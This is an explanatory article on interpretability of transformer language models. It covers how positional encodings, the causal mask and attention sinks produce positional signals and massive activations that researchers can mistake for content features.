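# Positional and periodic artifacts mistaken for meaningful features in sequence models

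## What is a positional artifact?

A sequence model is a neural network that processes ordered data such as text. The most familiar kind is the transformer, the design behind large language models. Interpretability researchers examine the numbers inside these networks to work out what they represent. A positional artifact is a pattern in those numbers that a researcher mistakes for a response to what the text says, when it comes from a word's place in the input, the way someone cut or formatted the input, or the method of analysis.

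Suppose that one unit in a language model fires only on the first 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of every text. To find out what the unit does, a researcher runs the model on a thousand news articles and lists the passages where the unit is most active. Nearly all of them open with a dateline, the city and date that news agencies put at the start of a report. The researcher labels the unit "news dateline", and nearly all the passages on the list fit the label.

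In a cookbook, the same unit would fire on "Preheat the oven to 180 degrees", and in a computer program it would fire on the licence notice at the top. If someone pasted a 50-token advertisement in front of a news article, the unit would fire on the advertisement and not on the dateline. The original articles could not have exposed the mistake. Even a date further down the page would not have helped, because neither a dateline detector nor a detector of the first 20 tokens would fire on it.

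### Inside a transformer

Software cuts a text into tokens, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A token's position is its place in the sequence, counted from the start. Designers usually add a positional encoding, which gives the model information about token order.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward block, which processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts each vector into a score for every possible next token. An activation is the vector the model computes for one token at one layer, or a single entry of that vector.

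Each layer adds to a token's vector rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) uses the term "residual stream" for the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

An attention block contains several attention heads that work in parallel. For every token a head computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. The dot product of token *i*'s query with token *j*'s key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

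weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Here *d* is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and the sum runs over all tokens *m* that token *i* may attend to, which in most language models are itself and the tokens before it. The head sums the value vectors, weighted by these proportions, and adds a transformed version of the result to token *i*'s residual stream. Some tokens, called attention sinks, receive much attention regardless of their content. They are usually the first token.

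*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) uses "neuron" to mean one entry of the intermediate vector inside a feedforward block. When the neuron is active, it adds its own fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Other researchers use the word for any single entry of an activation vector.

### How researchers look inside

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also study directions, which are weighted combinations of many entries in the activation vector. Principal component analysis (PCA) first finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most. It then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the previous ones. PCA can return at most as many directions as the vector has entries.

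A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gets around that limit. It is a small network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each learned direction, together with its activation, is called a latent, and most latents are zero on most tokens.

Neither method attaches meanings to what it finds, so interpreting the results is a separate step. The simplest way, used in the dateline example, is to collect the passages that activate a unit most and look for what they share. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that this procedure can yield plausible explanations even for arbitrarily chosen directions. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) notes that researchers with thousands of features to name typically use automatic interpretation. A language model given only the list of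 news openings would probably label the unit "dateline" too.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, named a broader problem the "interpretability illusion", in which the sentences that most activate a unit share a clear pattern in one dataset and a quite different pattern in another. For one neuron in BERT, an earlier language model from Google, the possible interpretations included song titles and "sentences beginning with a date". The paper did not trace the illusion to position, but a positional unit would readily produce it, since different kinds of text open in different ways.

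To build a probe, a researcher first picks a property, such as a word's part of speech, and then trains a small classifier or regression to predict it from activations. If the probe does well on new examples, the activations contain information correlated with the property.

A circuit is the set of model components and connections that carry out a given behaviour. Researchers look for circuits by intervening on the model's activations. They may run the model on a prompt about the capital of France, swap in an activation from a prompt about the capital of Italy, and check whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. They may also ablate a component (set its activation to zero or otherwise delete it) and see what the model can no longer do.

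### Content features and positional features

A content feature is a direction or unit whose activation depends on what the text says, while a positional feature's activation depends on where the token is in the sequence. Many units depend on both, so Voita and colleagues describe neurons that depend "largely (or solely)" on position.

Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, give a way to put numbers on the difference. They take many texts of equal length and split the activation at position *t* of text *c* into four parts:

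h(c, t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c, t)

The first part, μ, is the average over all tokens of all texts. The term pos(t) is the average over the texts at position *t*, minus μ, and ctx(c) is the average over the positions of text *c*, minus μ. The remainder, resid(c, t), is whatever the other three parts leave out, including the effect of individual words and any interaction between a word and its position.

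Suppose every text is 100 tokens long, and the unit from the opening example has activation 1 on the first 20 tokens and 0 on the rest. Then μ is 0.2, and pos(t) is 0.8 at the first 20 positions and −0.2 at the others. The remaining two parts are zero everywhere, so position accounts for all the variation.

A true dateline detector, by contrast, has activation 1 on the first 20 tokens of news articles and 0 everywhere else. In a collection that is half news and half recipes, its μ is 0.1 and its pos(t) at the opening positions is only 0.4. The context part is 0.1 for news and −0.1 for recipes, and the remainder is 0.4 on news openings and −0.4 on recipe openings. These values distinguish it from the positional unit. In a collection of only news articles, however, μ is 0.2, pos(t) is 0.8 at the opening positions and −0.2 elsewhere, and the other two parts are zero, the same as for the positional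 unit. The two units behave identically on every text in that collection, so no calculation on it can separate them.

### Four situations behind a wrong label

*The model uses the positional signal, and the observer mistakes it for a response to content.* Texts often open with a title or greeting, and the opening has no earlier sentence to refer back to, so a unit that marks the first 20 tokens can help the model predict what comes next. The researcher with the thousand articles would then be right that the unit matters but wrong about what it responds to. Switching the unit off could even seem to support the wrong label, because on news articles it might worsen the prediction of cities and dates, as switching off a real dateline feature would.

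*The positional signal is present, but the model does not use it.* The residual stream is a running sum, so positional information added at the model's input can remain twenty layers later, even if no later layer uses it. A probe trained to find datelines in news articles could succeed on this information alone. The probe's accuracy would not reveal the problem because, as Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers*, researchers train the probe separately from the model, so its success establishes a correlation but not that the model uses the information.

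It is hard to establish that a feature is unused, though. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) study features that look redundant for predicting the immediate next token and consider how much they influence later ones. A researcher who checks only the next prediction could miss that influence. An ablation can also leave behaviour unchanged because another pathway in the model compensates.

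*The analysis method makes the pattern.* *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Some spots in the brain seemed to respond because the standard analysis ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. The paper uses "dead salmon" for any full analysis that returns an explanation from a system known to contain no relevant mechanism.

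If a researcher tests 10,000 units for a link with news openings at the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 500 will pass even if none of them has one. Other methods can also produce false patterns. PCA, for example, can produce smooth waves from data that contain no cycle.

The obvious control is to repeat the analysis on an untrained network, but a positional pattern found there may not be an artifact of the method. An untrained transformer with a positional encoding already carries information about token order, so the pattern may reflect a real signal that was present before training.

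The pattern comes from data in which position and content go together. Sometimes the overlap exists only in the researcher's sample, as with the thousand news articles, and a wider choice of texts removes it. It can also lie in the training data. A model trained on nothing but agency reports would have seen datelines only at the start of texts. A unit that responds to early positions would serve that model as well as one that responds to a city, a date and a dash, or one that requires both the position and the content. Whether the unit detects datelines can then be tested only on texts unlike those in training, such as a report with its dateline in the middle. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the general problem non-identifiability, meaning that several incompatible explanations fit the observations equally well.

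These situations can occur together. In the opening example, a narrow sample hides the error, and the model may well use the unit.

### Whose artifact?

In experimental science, an artifact is usually a result that comes from the experimental setup rather than the phenomenon under study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* records both this sense and the archaeologist's. The experimental sense fits a pattern created by the analysis method, but it doesn't fit the dateline unit well, because the unit exists, fires where the researcher says it does, and may serve a useful function.

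A broader definition by the philosopher Carl Craver and the anthropologist Talia Dan-Cohen fits better. *One researcher’s artifact is another’s result*, an article from Washington University in St. Louis, where both work, summarises it. The causal part of the definition is that something disrupts the chain of causes between what scientists observe and what they want to learn about, and the pragmatic part is that the scientists' question determines which chain is the right one. Kidney stones, for example, produce sparkles on a sonogram. The sparkles are an artifact to someone studying anatomy, since there are none in the kidney itself, but to a medical researcher they are a sign that something is scattering the sound waves in a distinctive way.

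The researcher in the dateline example was looking for an activation that depends on news content and found one that depends on token count, so the pattern is an artifact for that purpose. A colleague who studies how models track position could publish the same plot as a finding. "Artifact" therefore describes how the observer interpreted the signal, not what the signal does in the model. Researchers can test the label by comparing texts in which position and content vary independently, but they need interventions to test whether the model's predictions depend on the signal. A researcher who learns that the "news dateline" label was wrong and deletes the unit as noise may worsen the model's predictions at the start of every text.

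## How do positional encodings leave waves and location codes in activations?

A unit that fires on the first 20 tokens of every text needs information about position. The attention formula does not supply it, because queries and keys depend on what the tokens are. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (Li, 2026) shows that if every token can attend to every other, shuffling the input shuffles the output in the same way. Such a model produces the same three vectors for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", in a different order.

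A positional encoding supplies missing information about sequence order, and the type of encoding determines where traces of position appear. Some encodings add position to the residual stream before the first layer. Others change only the attention scores, so position reaches the residual stream gradually, if at all.

### Sine waves at the input

The original transformer of 2017 added a fixed vector to each token's vector before the first layer. For position *t* in a model whose vectors have *d* entries, the entries of the added vector come in pairs:

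PE(t, 2i) = sin(t / 10000^(2i/d))

PE(t, 2i+1) = cos(t / 10000^(2i/d))

Pair *i* repeats every 2π · 10000^(2i/d) tokens. The wavelengths start at about 6.3 tokens for the first pair and grow by a constant factor from pair to pair towards 2π × 10,000, or about 62,800 tokens. Li compares the pairs to clocks running at different speeds. Fast clocks distinguish neighbouring tokens but soon repeat, and slow clocks, which barely move from one token to the next, distinguish distant parts of the text. In a toy model with eight dimensions, the four wavelengths are about 6.3, 63, 628 and 6,283 tokens.

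Averaging one entry of these input vectors over many texts and plotting it against position produces a sine wave, even if the texts are random words. A researcher who didn't know about the encoding might notice a period of 63 tokens, roughly the length of a short paragraph, and conclude that the model tracks paragraphs.

The encoding pairs each sine with a cosine because the two together give a point on a circle, and moving *k* tokens along the text turns that point by the same angle wherever it starts. A single fixed matrix can therefore convert the code for any position into the code for the position *k* tokens later. The dot product of the codes for positions *m* and *n* is a sum of cosines of the form cos((m − n)θ), so it depends only on the distance between them. The model does not use this dot product directly as an attention score, because the score also involves the word vectors and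 the learned query and key matrices. The model therefore has to learn to use this structure during training.

### The helix in GPT-2

GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, uses a table of 1,024 vectors instead of such a formula, with one vector for each position it can handle. Training adjusts these vectors along with the rest of the network. The design doesn't require neighbouring positions to have similar vectors.

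GPT-2 learns its position vectors, but they end up similar to sinusoidal encodings. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, applied PCA to these vectors and found a helix. In the smallest version of the model, whose vectors have 768 entries, three directions account for about 90 per cent of the variance. The points circle an axis as they advance along it, so plotting a single coordinate against position gives a wave.

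Researchers have not settled why training produces this shape. In a helix, as in the sinusoidal code, a step of *k* tokens is the same movement at every position, and GPT-2 has no other encoding for expressing "the previous word". That would explain why a helix is useful, but not why other models with the same kind of table lack one.

Luo and Love (2025), in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, computed the cosine similarity between every pair of learned position vectors in models from several families. In GPT-2, the similarity rises and falls as the distance between positions grows. Among Meta's OPT models, which were trained on general text, the 350-million-parameter version oscillates in the same way, but the 125-million version and the larger ones do not. In Galactica, trained on academic papers, the similarity is periodic in the smaller versions but comes closer to a simple decline with distance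 at 6.7 billion parameters. CodeParrot, a GPT-2 design trained on Python code, has a distinct periodic pattern at 110 million parameters and a different pattern at 1.5 billion.

Luo and Love also examined small GPT-2 models trained on neuroscience articles with the words in forward, backward or permuted order. In these models, the similarity fell weakly over about 450 tokens, dipped below zero and then returned to zero. It did not oscillate strongly as it did in GPT-2.

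The peaks fall at different distances in models trained on similar text, which is evidence against the waves following some rhythm in language, such as the typical length of a sentence or paragraph. Luo and Love consider it unlikely that the waves capture the hierarchical structure of text. They leave open whether the waves help the model tell positions apart or are a by-product of training. The variation between OPT models of different sizes shows that a learned table does not have to be periodic, so the helix is a property of GPT-2 and some of its relatives.

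### Rotary encoding and the attention scores

Most open models since Llama use RoPE, which rotates queries and keys inside each attention head and leaves the input vectors unchanged. The research group EleutherAI gave an early derivation in 2021 using complex numbers, but ordinary geometry is enough to explain it.

Split a head's query into pairs of entries and treat each pair as an arrow in a plane. Do the same with the key. For one such pair, let the query's arrow have length *a* and angle α, and the key's arrow length *b* and angle β. RoPE turns the query's arrow by *mθ*, where *m* is the query token's position, and the key's arrow by *nθ*, where *n* is the key token's position. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so this pair contributes

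a·b·cos((α + mθ) − (β + nθ)) = a·b·cos((m − n)θ + φ), where φ = α − β.

The two positions survive only as a difference. Adding up all the pairs gives the attention score before the softmax:

score(m, n) = (1/√d) · Σᵣ aᵣbᵣ cos((m − n)θᵣ + φᵣ)

The frequency θᵣ is fixed by design, but the amplitude aᵣbᵣ and the phase φᵣ depend on the query and key vectors, and therefore on content. *LLM Biases* (2026) arrives at the same form and concludes that every term mixes distance with content, so an exact RoPE score has no separate positional factor.

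The frequencies follow the sinusoidal recipe, θᵣ = base^(−2r/d), with *d* now the size of the head. The classic base is 10,000. Llama 3 uses 500,000, which stretches every wavelength except the first. For a head with 128 dimensions, and so 64 pairs, the wavelengths in tokens are approximately:

| Pair | Base 10,000 | Base 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 16 | 63 | 167 |
| 32 | 628 | 4,440 |
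| 48 | 6,280 | 118,000 |
| 63 | 54,400 | 2.6 million |

Many of these waves never complete a cycle in practice. Li gives the example of Llama 2, which has 128-dimensional heads, base 10,000 and a training length of 4,096 tokens. Of the 64 pairs, 46 complete at least one full turn during training, and the other 18 do not. A plot of one of those 18 over a whole text would look like a steady trend or a single bend, and a reader could easily miss that it is part of a wave.

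The fastest waves are easy to see. If a head relies mostly on pair 0, with φ equal to zero, a token 3 places back gets a factor of cos(3), about −0.99, and a token 6 places back gets cos(6), about 0.96. Averaged over many texts, the head's attention would rise and fall roughly every six tokens, which someone might mistake for the length of a phrase.

RoPE need not make attention fade with distance, although it is often said to. The paper that introduced it discussed such a tendency when many frequencies add up, but Li points out that each term oscillates and that nothing guarantees a steady decline for a particular head and pair of tokens. *LLM Biases* likewise concludes that RoPE can favour some distances over others without necessarily favouring recent or early tokens.

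Sinusoidal encoding adds a wave to each token's vector once, at the input. RoPE adds nothing to that vector. It rotates the queries and keys at every layer, but normally not the value vectors, which are what the head copies into the residual stream. A regular wave along the text in a RoPE model's residual stream therefore needs another explanation, even if its wavelength matches one in the table.

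Software usually stores keys after rotation, to avoid recomputing them for each new token, so a PCA of stored keys will tend to show circles for any text. The waves can also reach the residual stream indirectly, because the attention scores determine how the head mixes the values. This leaves little trace far from the start of a text, since a head that attends most to tokens six places back does so at both position 500 and position 501. The exception is a start marker, which is the same token in the same place in every text. Its distance from the current token grows by one with each position, so the attention it receives can in principle rise and fall with absolute position.

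### ALiBi and the causal mask

ALiBi, another encoding that works on the scores, uses no waves. It subtracts a penalty proportional to distance:

score(m, n) = qₘ · kₙ / √d − s(m − n)

In ALiBi, each head has its own fixed slope *s*. A head with a steep slope attends only to nearby tokens, while one with a shallow slope can attend to tokens much further back. Like RoPE, ALiBi adds nothing to a token's vector.

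Models with RoPE or ALiBi still come to represent absolute position, and so do language models with no positional encoding. This happens because the causal mask lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The softmax therefore divides the same total weight among one token at the first position and ten at the tenth.

If an attention head gives equal weight to every token it can see, and the text begins with a start marker whose value vector has a 1 in some entry where every other token has a 0, then the head's output in that entry at position *t* is 1/*t*. This is 1 at the first token, 0.1 at the tenth and 0.001 at the thousandth. Later layers can read position from that number, but neighboring positions become harder to distinguish further into the text. The output differs by about 0.009 between the tenth and eleventh tokens, and by about a millionth between the thousandth and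 the next.

Position information can arise without a special marker. Neighbouring tokens average over almost the same set of earlier tokens, so their outputs are more alike than those of distant tokens. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) tests whether this similarity can encode position. One experiment used small probes to predict a token's place in a 32-token input from the full output vector, the variance of its entries, or its similarity to the vector at the last position. In layers two to six of trained models, variance alone predicted position less accurately than the full vector, which suggests that these models do not rely only on the shrinking variance that averaging produces.

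*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) reports an experiment on sequences in which the useful information was consistently at the beginning or at the end. Models with a causal mask and no positional encoding learned the bias towards the beginning but not the one towards the end. They should have learned both if the mask were a full substitute for a positional encoding.

Larger models seem to distinguish positions further into the input. In *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) continued training TinyLlama, a language model of about a billion parameters, in several versions, including one with no encoding. They averaged the activations at each position over 32,000 texts. After the first layer, only about the first four positions had distinctive averages, and the rest looked alike. By the seventh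 layer, the averages differed all along the 2,048-token input. The first-layer pattern also appeared in Llama-3-8B, Yi-9B and Qwen1.5-7B, which use RoPE.

This suggests that position spreads from the first few tokens to the rest. Dong and colleagues observed this spread in a version of the model where each token could attend only to the previous 512. The stretch of text with distinctive averages grew by 512 tokens with each further layer, which is the fastest that information from the start of the text can travel under that restriction.

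They also removed the position-specific part of the average from the first four tokens in the attention layers of the version with no encoding. The positional averages beyond token 256 then no longer resembled the originals (cosine similarity −0.18). When they did the same to tokens 4 to 256 instead, the similarity stayed at 0.90. The first four tokens are the source, though the first token of a text is unusual in other ways, so removing part of it may damage more than the positional signal.

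The two sets of results are compatible. A small model's failure to learn a bias is a weaker test of what the mask can convey than an average over thousands of texts in a model trained on billions of tokens. Activations can still carry positional information when no positional encoding is added to the residual stream.

### How much of an activation is position?

Song and Zhong measured this by splitting activations into a global mean, a positional mean, a context mean and a remainder. They tested GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM (which uses ALiBi) and Llama 2 (which uses RoPE). Their inputs were 512 tokens long, and they left out the first token because it distorts the results.

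To compare sizes they used the largest singular value, which measures how far a set of vectors extends along its longest direction. Dividing the figure for the positional means by the figure for the activations, after subtracting the global mean, gives the "relative norm". A value of 0.84 means that the positional part reaches 84 per cent as far along its longest direction as the activations do along theirs. It does not mean that position makes up 84 per cent of the activation. On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, the results were:

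| Model | Encoding | At the input | Next layer measured | Average over layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | learned vectors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| BERT | learned vectors | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| BLOOM | ALiBi | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Llama 2 | RoPE | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The Llama 2 average ranged from 0.07 on Wikipedia text to 0.21 on computer code. In the two models that add position vectors at the input, position dominates the longest direction through most of the network. The value for GPT-2 stays above 0.97 up to the eighth of its twelve layers, then drops to 0.08 at the output, where the model must predict the next word and position information is no longer needed. BLOOM and Llama 2 start with almost no positional part and acquire one as soon as attention has acted, as expected from the causal mask.

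GPT-2's layers must keep adding position information to the activations, because an unchanged copy of the input position vectors would soon be negligible by comparison. The average length of an activation vector grows more than a hundredfold between the input and the final layer, and the activations after the first layer are nearly at right angles to those at the input.

The positional part also occupies few directions. Song and Zhong estimated between 9 and 13 on average in the four pretrained models, out of 768 or more available. Even that may be too high for Llama 2. By another of their measures, which discounts weak directions, nearly all of Llama 2's positional part lies along a single direction in most layers after the input. A few unusual early positions could produce this result, and so could a gradual drift across the whole text, so the figure of 0.14 alone does not establish that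 Llama 2 has a detailed map of positions like GPT-2's.

The positional mean may reflect content as well as position. Texts tend to open in similar ways, so an average over real texts at position 5 may contain some typical opening content. Song and Zhong avoided this problem by feeding BLOOM random tokens, which have no typical openings. The smooth, low-dimensional shape persisted, and the ten lowest frequencies accounted for about 96 per cent of the pattern of similarities between positions. For GPT-2, which was trained mainly on web pages, the figure was 99.5 per cent on computer code.

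### Smoothness and slow waves

The same low frequencies appear in models with quite different encodings, and Song and Zhong proved a theorem that helps to explain why. Let *G* be the table of cosine similarities between the positional means at every pair of positions in a sequence of length *T*. The theorem compares *G* with a table built from only the *k* slowest cosine waves:

(1/T) · ‖G − (FB)(FB)ᵀ‖ ≤ 6D / (8k)^p

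The columns of *F* are the *k* slow waves, and *B* is a matrix of weights that mixes them. *D* measures how abruptly the similarities change from one position to the next, using differences of order *p* scaled to the length of the sequence. With ten waves and *p* equal to 2, the right-hand side is less than a thousandth of *D*. The fastest of those ten waves completes fewer than five cycles over the whole text.

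So if the positional code changes gradually, a few slow waves will describe it well. Gradual change is the theorem's only condition, so the theorem applies even if the model doesn't count in cycles, and whether training shaped the code for some purpose or the code just drifts along the text.

Positional similarities do not always change gradually, however. When Song and Zhong trained a small transformer only to add numbers, its positional similarities had many jumps, and the ten lowest frequencies explained about half of the pattern. Replacing the learned vectors with RoPE did not make the pattern smooth. Addition depends heavily on where one number ends and the next begins, whereas in prose the 200th position seldom differs much from the 201st.

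Researchers disagree about whether position can be separated from content in this way. Song and Zhong found that the positional and context means are nearly orthogonal in GPT-2, with an average cosine of 0.05 on OpenWebText, compared with about 0.1 for random vectors. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) objects that position vectors are not orthogonal to word vectors, and that there is no unique way to extract the part of an attention pattern that depends only on distance. It calls position and content almost impossible to decouple. In Llama 2 the cosine between the positional and context means was between 0.19 and 0.32, which gives the objection some support. The three averages and the remainder add up to the activation by construction, so the fact that they do is not evidence that the model uses the positional mean as a separate quantity. The case that it does is better in GPT-2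 than in Llama 2.

### Measurements on newer models

GPT-2 and Llama 2 are old models. The most useful recent measurements cover Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, which are also well behind the current frontier. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) tested whether attention scores depend on the absolute positions of tokens, since RoPE is supposed to encode only the distance between them. For each head, they first predicted the scores from distance alone, fitting a separate value for every distance. They then added the absolute positions of the two tokens and measured how much more of the variance this explained.

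On Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens, the gain averaged only 1.2 to 1.8 per cent, but it varied greatly with query position. It was 25 to 31 per cent for the first five positions, about 3 per cent for positions 13 to 25, and only 0.3 per cent beyond position 200. In the Llama model, random tokens gave nearly the same average as real text, so typical openings cannot be the cause. A unit that marks the first 20 tokens could use much more positional information from these models' scores than one that marks tokens 200 to 220.

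Ruscio and colleagues trace the effect to two sources: the softmax denominator, which covers more tokens as the text goes on, and position-dependent activations that earlier layers have written into the residual stream. When they removed the causal mask, the average gain fell to between 9 and 35 per cent of its former size, which they take as the residual stream's share. This split is rough, and the evidence that the mask matters is much stronger than the evidence for how much it matters. They removed the mask from models trained with it, which they acknowledge can also change the activations. Their measure is also defined on scores before the softmax, where the denominator does not yet appear, so the mask could affect it only through earlier layers. The residual stream's share also depends on how one averages. In Mistral, it is 12 per cent when calculated from the average over all heads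 and 66 per cent when calculated layer by layer.

The residual-stream part is not concentrated in a single direction either. In Llama 3.2 1B, deleting the direction that best predicts position reduced the average gain by only 3 per cent.

If absolute position enters a RoPE model mainly through the causal mask, a RoPE model without that mask should encode little absolute position. In *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026) trained six-layer BERT-type models, in which every token can attend to every other, and fitted a linear probe to predict each token's position in a 512-token text. With learned position vectors added at the input, the probe explained 99 per cent of the variance in the first two layers. With RoPE, it explained at most 32 per cent in any layer and 6 per cent in the last. With learned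 biases for distance, it reached 50 per cent at one layer. The models are tiny by current standards, but they share the same data and training, so the comparison is clean.

Some designs deliberately keep position separate from content. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) studies an attention design that compresses the information for keys and values into a short vector. Probes on that vector recovered information about entities almost as well as probes on the residual stream, but they identified which of 16 stretches of the text a token came from only 13 to 22 per cent of the time. The paper calls this near chance, although guessing among 16 equal stretches would be right about 6 per cent of the time, so the vector does carry some information about position.

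Lequeu and colleagues separated position more strictly, giving it 48 entries of its own in each token's vector and making the model predict missing words from the other 720. The learned position vectors formed a smooth curve, with 94 per cent of their variance in two directions and almost all of it at low frequencies. In the ordinary model with learned vectors, the top two directions held only 23 per cent of the variance, and high-frequency waves dominated them. Position took the simpler, slowly varying form when it had its own entries, although the text was the same in both cases.

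In deeper layers, the 48 entries of the separated code began to group tokens by sentence, so the codes for two neighbouring words on either side of a full stop moved apart. A direction that had started as a count of tokens came to depend on where the punctuation fell. This grouping appeared only when the feedforward blocks could combine positional and content entries.

Information that seems positional can also come mostly from the words themselves. Lequeu and colleagues trained a probe to predict how far through its sentence a token was. In the middle layers, the content entries alone explained about three quarters of the variance, while the positional entries explained about 6 per cent.

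## Why does the first token stand out whatever it says?

Positional effects are strongest at the start of a text. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* that, in most of the model's layers, tokens in the second half of a 40-token passage give the first token more than half of their attention. The first token's vector in the residual stream is also more than ten times as long as those of other tokens, except in the early layers and the last one.

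The first token receives heavy attention, which makes it an attention sink, and its vector is unusually long. The word itself has little to do with either effect. The extra length comes from massive activations, a few entries of the vector that are far larger than the rest and nearly the same for every text. Sinks and massive activations usually occur at the same token, and in some models one partly causes the other, but recent experiments have produced each without much of the other.

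### A place for surplus attention

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named the phenomenon in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted to run language models on endless text, so they kept only the keys and values of the most recent 1,024 tokens in memory. Llama-2-13B broke down once the opening tokens had dropped out. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, was 5,158 on a long book. Perplexity was 5.40 when they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

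To test whether the meaning of the opening words mattered, Xiao and colleagues replaced the book's first four tokens with line breaks, and perplexity was still only 5.60. The model depended on having some token in those positions, almost regardless of which.

Their explanation starts from the softmax function, which makes a head's attention weights add up to one. Suppose a head copies information from the last mention of a person's name, and no name has appeared yet. If all 100 visible tokens get a score of 0, each receives 1 per cent of the weight, and the head adds the average of 100 irrelevant value vectors to the residual stream. If the first token gets a score of 8 and the rest stay at 0, the first token receives e⁸ / (e⁸ + 99), or about 97 per cent. If its value vector is small, the head then adds almost nothing. A name that appears later with a score of 12 would still receive nearly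 all the attention.

The first token suits this role because, under the causal mask, it is the only one that every token can attend to.

Sometimes several opening tokens share this role. Llama-2-7B recovered fully only with about four opening tokens kept. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to training texts that began with a more or less random token. When they trained a small model with the same learnable token at the start of every text, keeping that token alone was enough.

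The surplus-attention account predicts that a model with a purpose-built sink will not send its surplus attention to the first token. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports a test in which a learnable sink absorbed much of the attention in some heads, while the first token remained the main sink in others.

### A handful of enormous numbers

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) counts an activation as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. A short sentence produces about 40,000 activations in one layer of Llama-2-7B, with a median magnitude of 0.2. At most four of them are massive, and the largest is about 2,600.

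In that model, the massive activations always occur in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. A researcher who fed the model one sentence at a time could easily label dimension 2533 "sentence boundary". Only a longer text would show that the second full stop does not produce a massive activation there. In GPT-2 and Llama-2-13B, massive activations occur only at the first token, while in Mixtral they also occur at some delimiters and at words such as "and" and "of".

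The dimension numbers are arbitrary. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three versions of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed. The three largest dimensions at the sink token were 357, 130 and 966 in one version, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third.

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested whether Llama-2-7B needs its massive activations. They set the four entries to zero in the layer where they first appear, and average accuracy on five standard tests fell from 69 to 37 per cent. Zeroing the same number of ordinary entries did no harm. They then set the massive entries to their average values over 100 texts, and accuracy did not change. The model therefore relies on these entries being present but not on how they vary between texts, so they are in effect constants in the residual stream.

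### The circuit in GPT-2

Ran-Milo and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 turns such constants into a sink. The model computes a query by multiplying a token's vector by a matrix and adding a fixed learned vector, the query bias. It computes keys in the same way. Leaving out normalisation and scaling, the score that token *i* gives token *j* is

score(i, j) = (xᵢW_Q + b_Q) · (xⱼW_K + b_K)

Multiplying this out gives four terms. One of them, b_Q · (xⱼW_K), does not depend on token *i*. It raises or lowers token *j*'s score by the same amount for every token that attends to it, and it is far larger at the first token than anywhere else.

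The first token stands out because GPT-2 adds the same position vector, p₁, to whatever token comes first. The first layer's feedforward block, or MLP, transforms p₁ into a new signal, approximately MLP(p₁) + p₁. Most of this signal's 768 entries are close to zero, but entries 138, 378 and 447, called massive activations, are each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. In almost every layer, the query bias and the key projection W_K combine to give their greatest weight to the same three entries, so the first token gets a high attention score in many heads.

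To test each part, Ran-Milo and colleagues used 300 passages, 100 each of film reviews, maths problems and computer code, cut to 40 tokens. They measured the attention that the last 20 tokens gave to the first token, averaged over all heads in layers 4 to 11 of 12. If every token spread its attention evenly, the figure would be about 0.034.

| Intervention | Attention to first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
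| Set the first token's word vector to zero | 0.561 |
| Replace the first position vector with the second | 0.017 |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 |
| Set the query bias to zero in every layer | 0.251 |
| Skip all feedforward blocks | 0.283 |
| Swap the processed signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Make the same swap with the raw position vectors | 0.557 |
| Make the key projection ignore the three massive entries | 0.367 |
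| Make it ignore three random entries | 0.563 |

Deleting the BOS token, which marks the beginning of a sequence, changes almost nothing, but replacing its position vector removes the attention sink. Both changes, made in the output of the first feedforward block, show that later layers respond to the processed signal rather than the raw position vector.

The circuit explains only part of the effect, even in GPT-2. Without the query bias, the first token still gets about seven times the attention it would get from an equal split. Skipping every feedforward block must also disturb much else in the model, so that row is weaker evidence than the swaps. The tested model has 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

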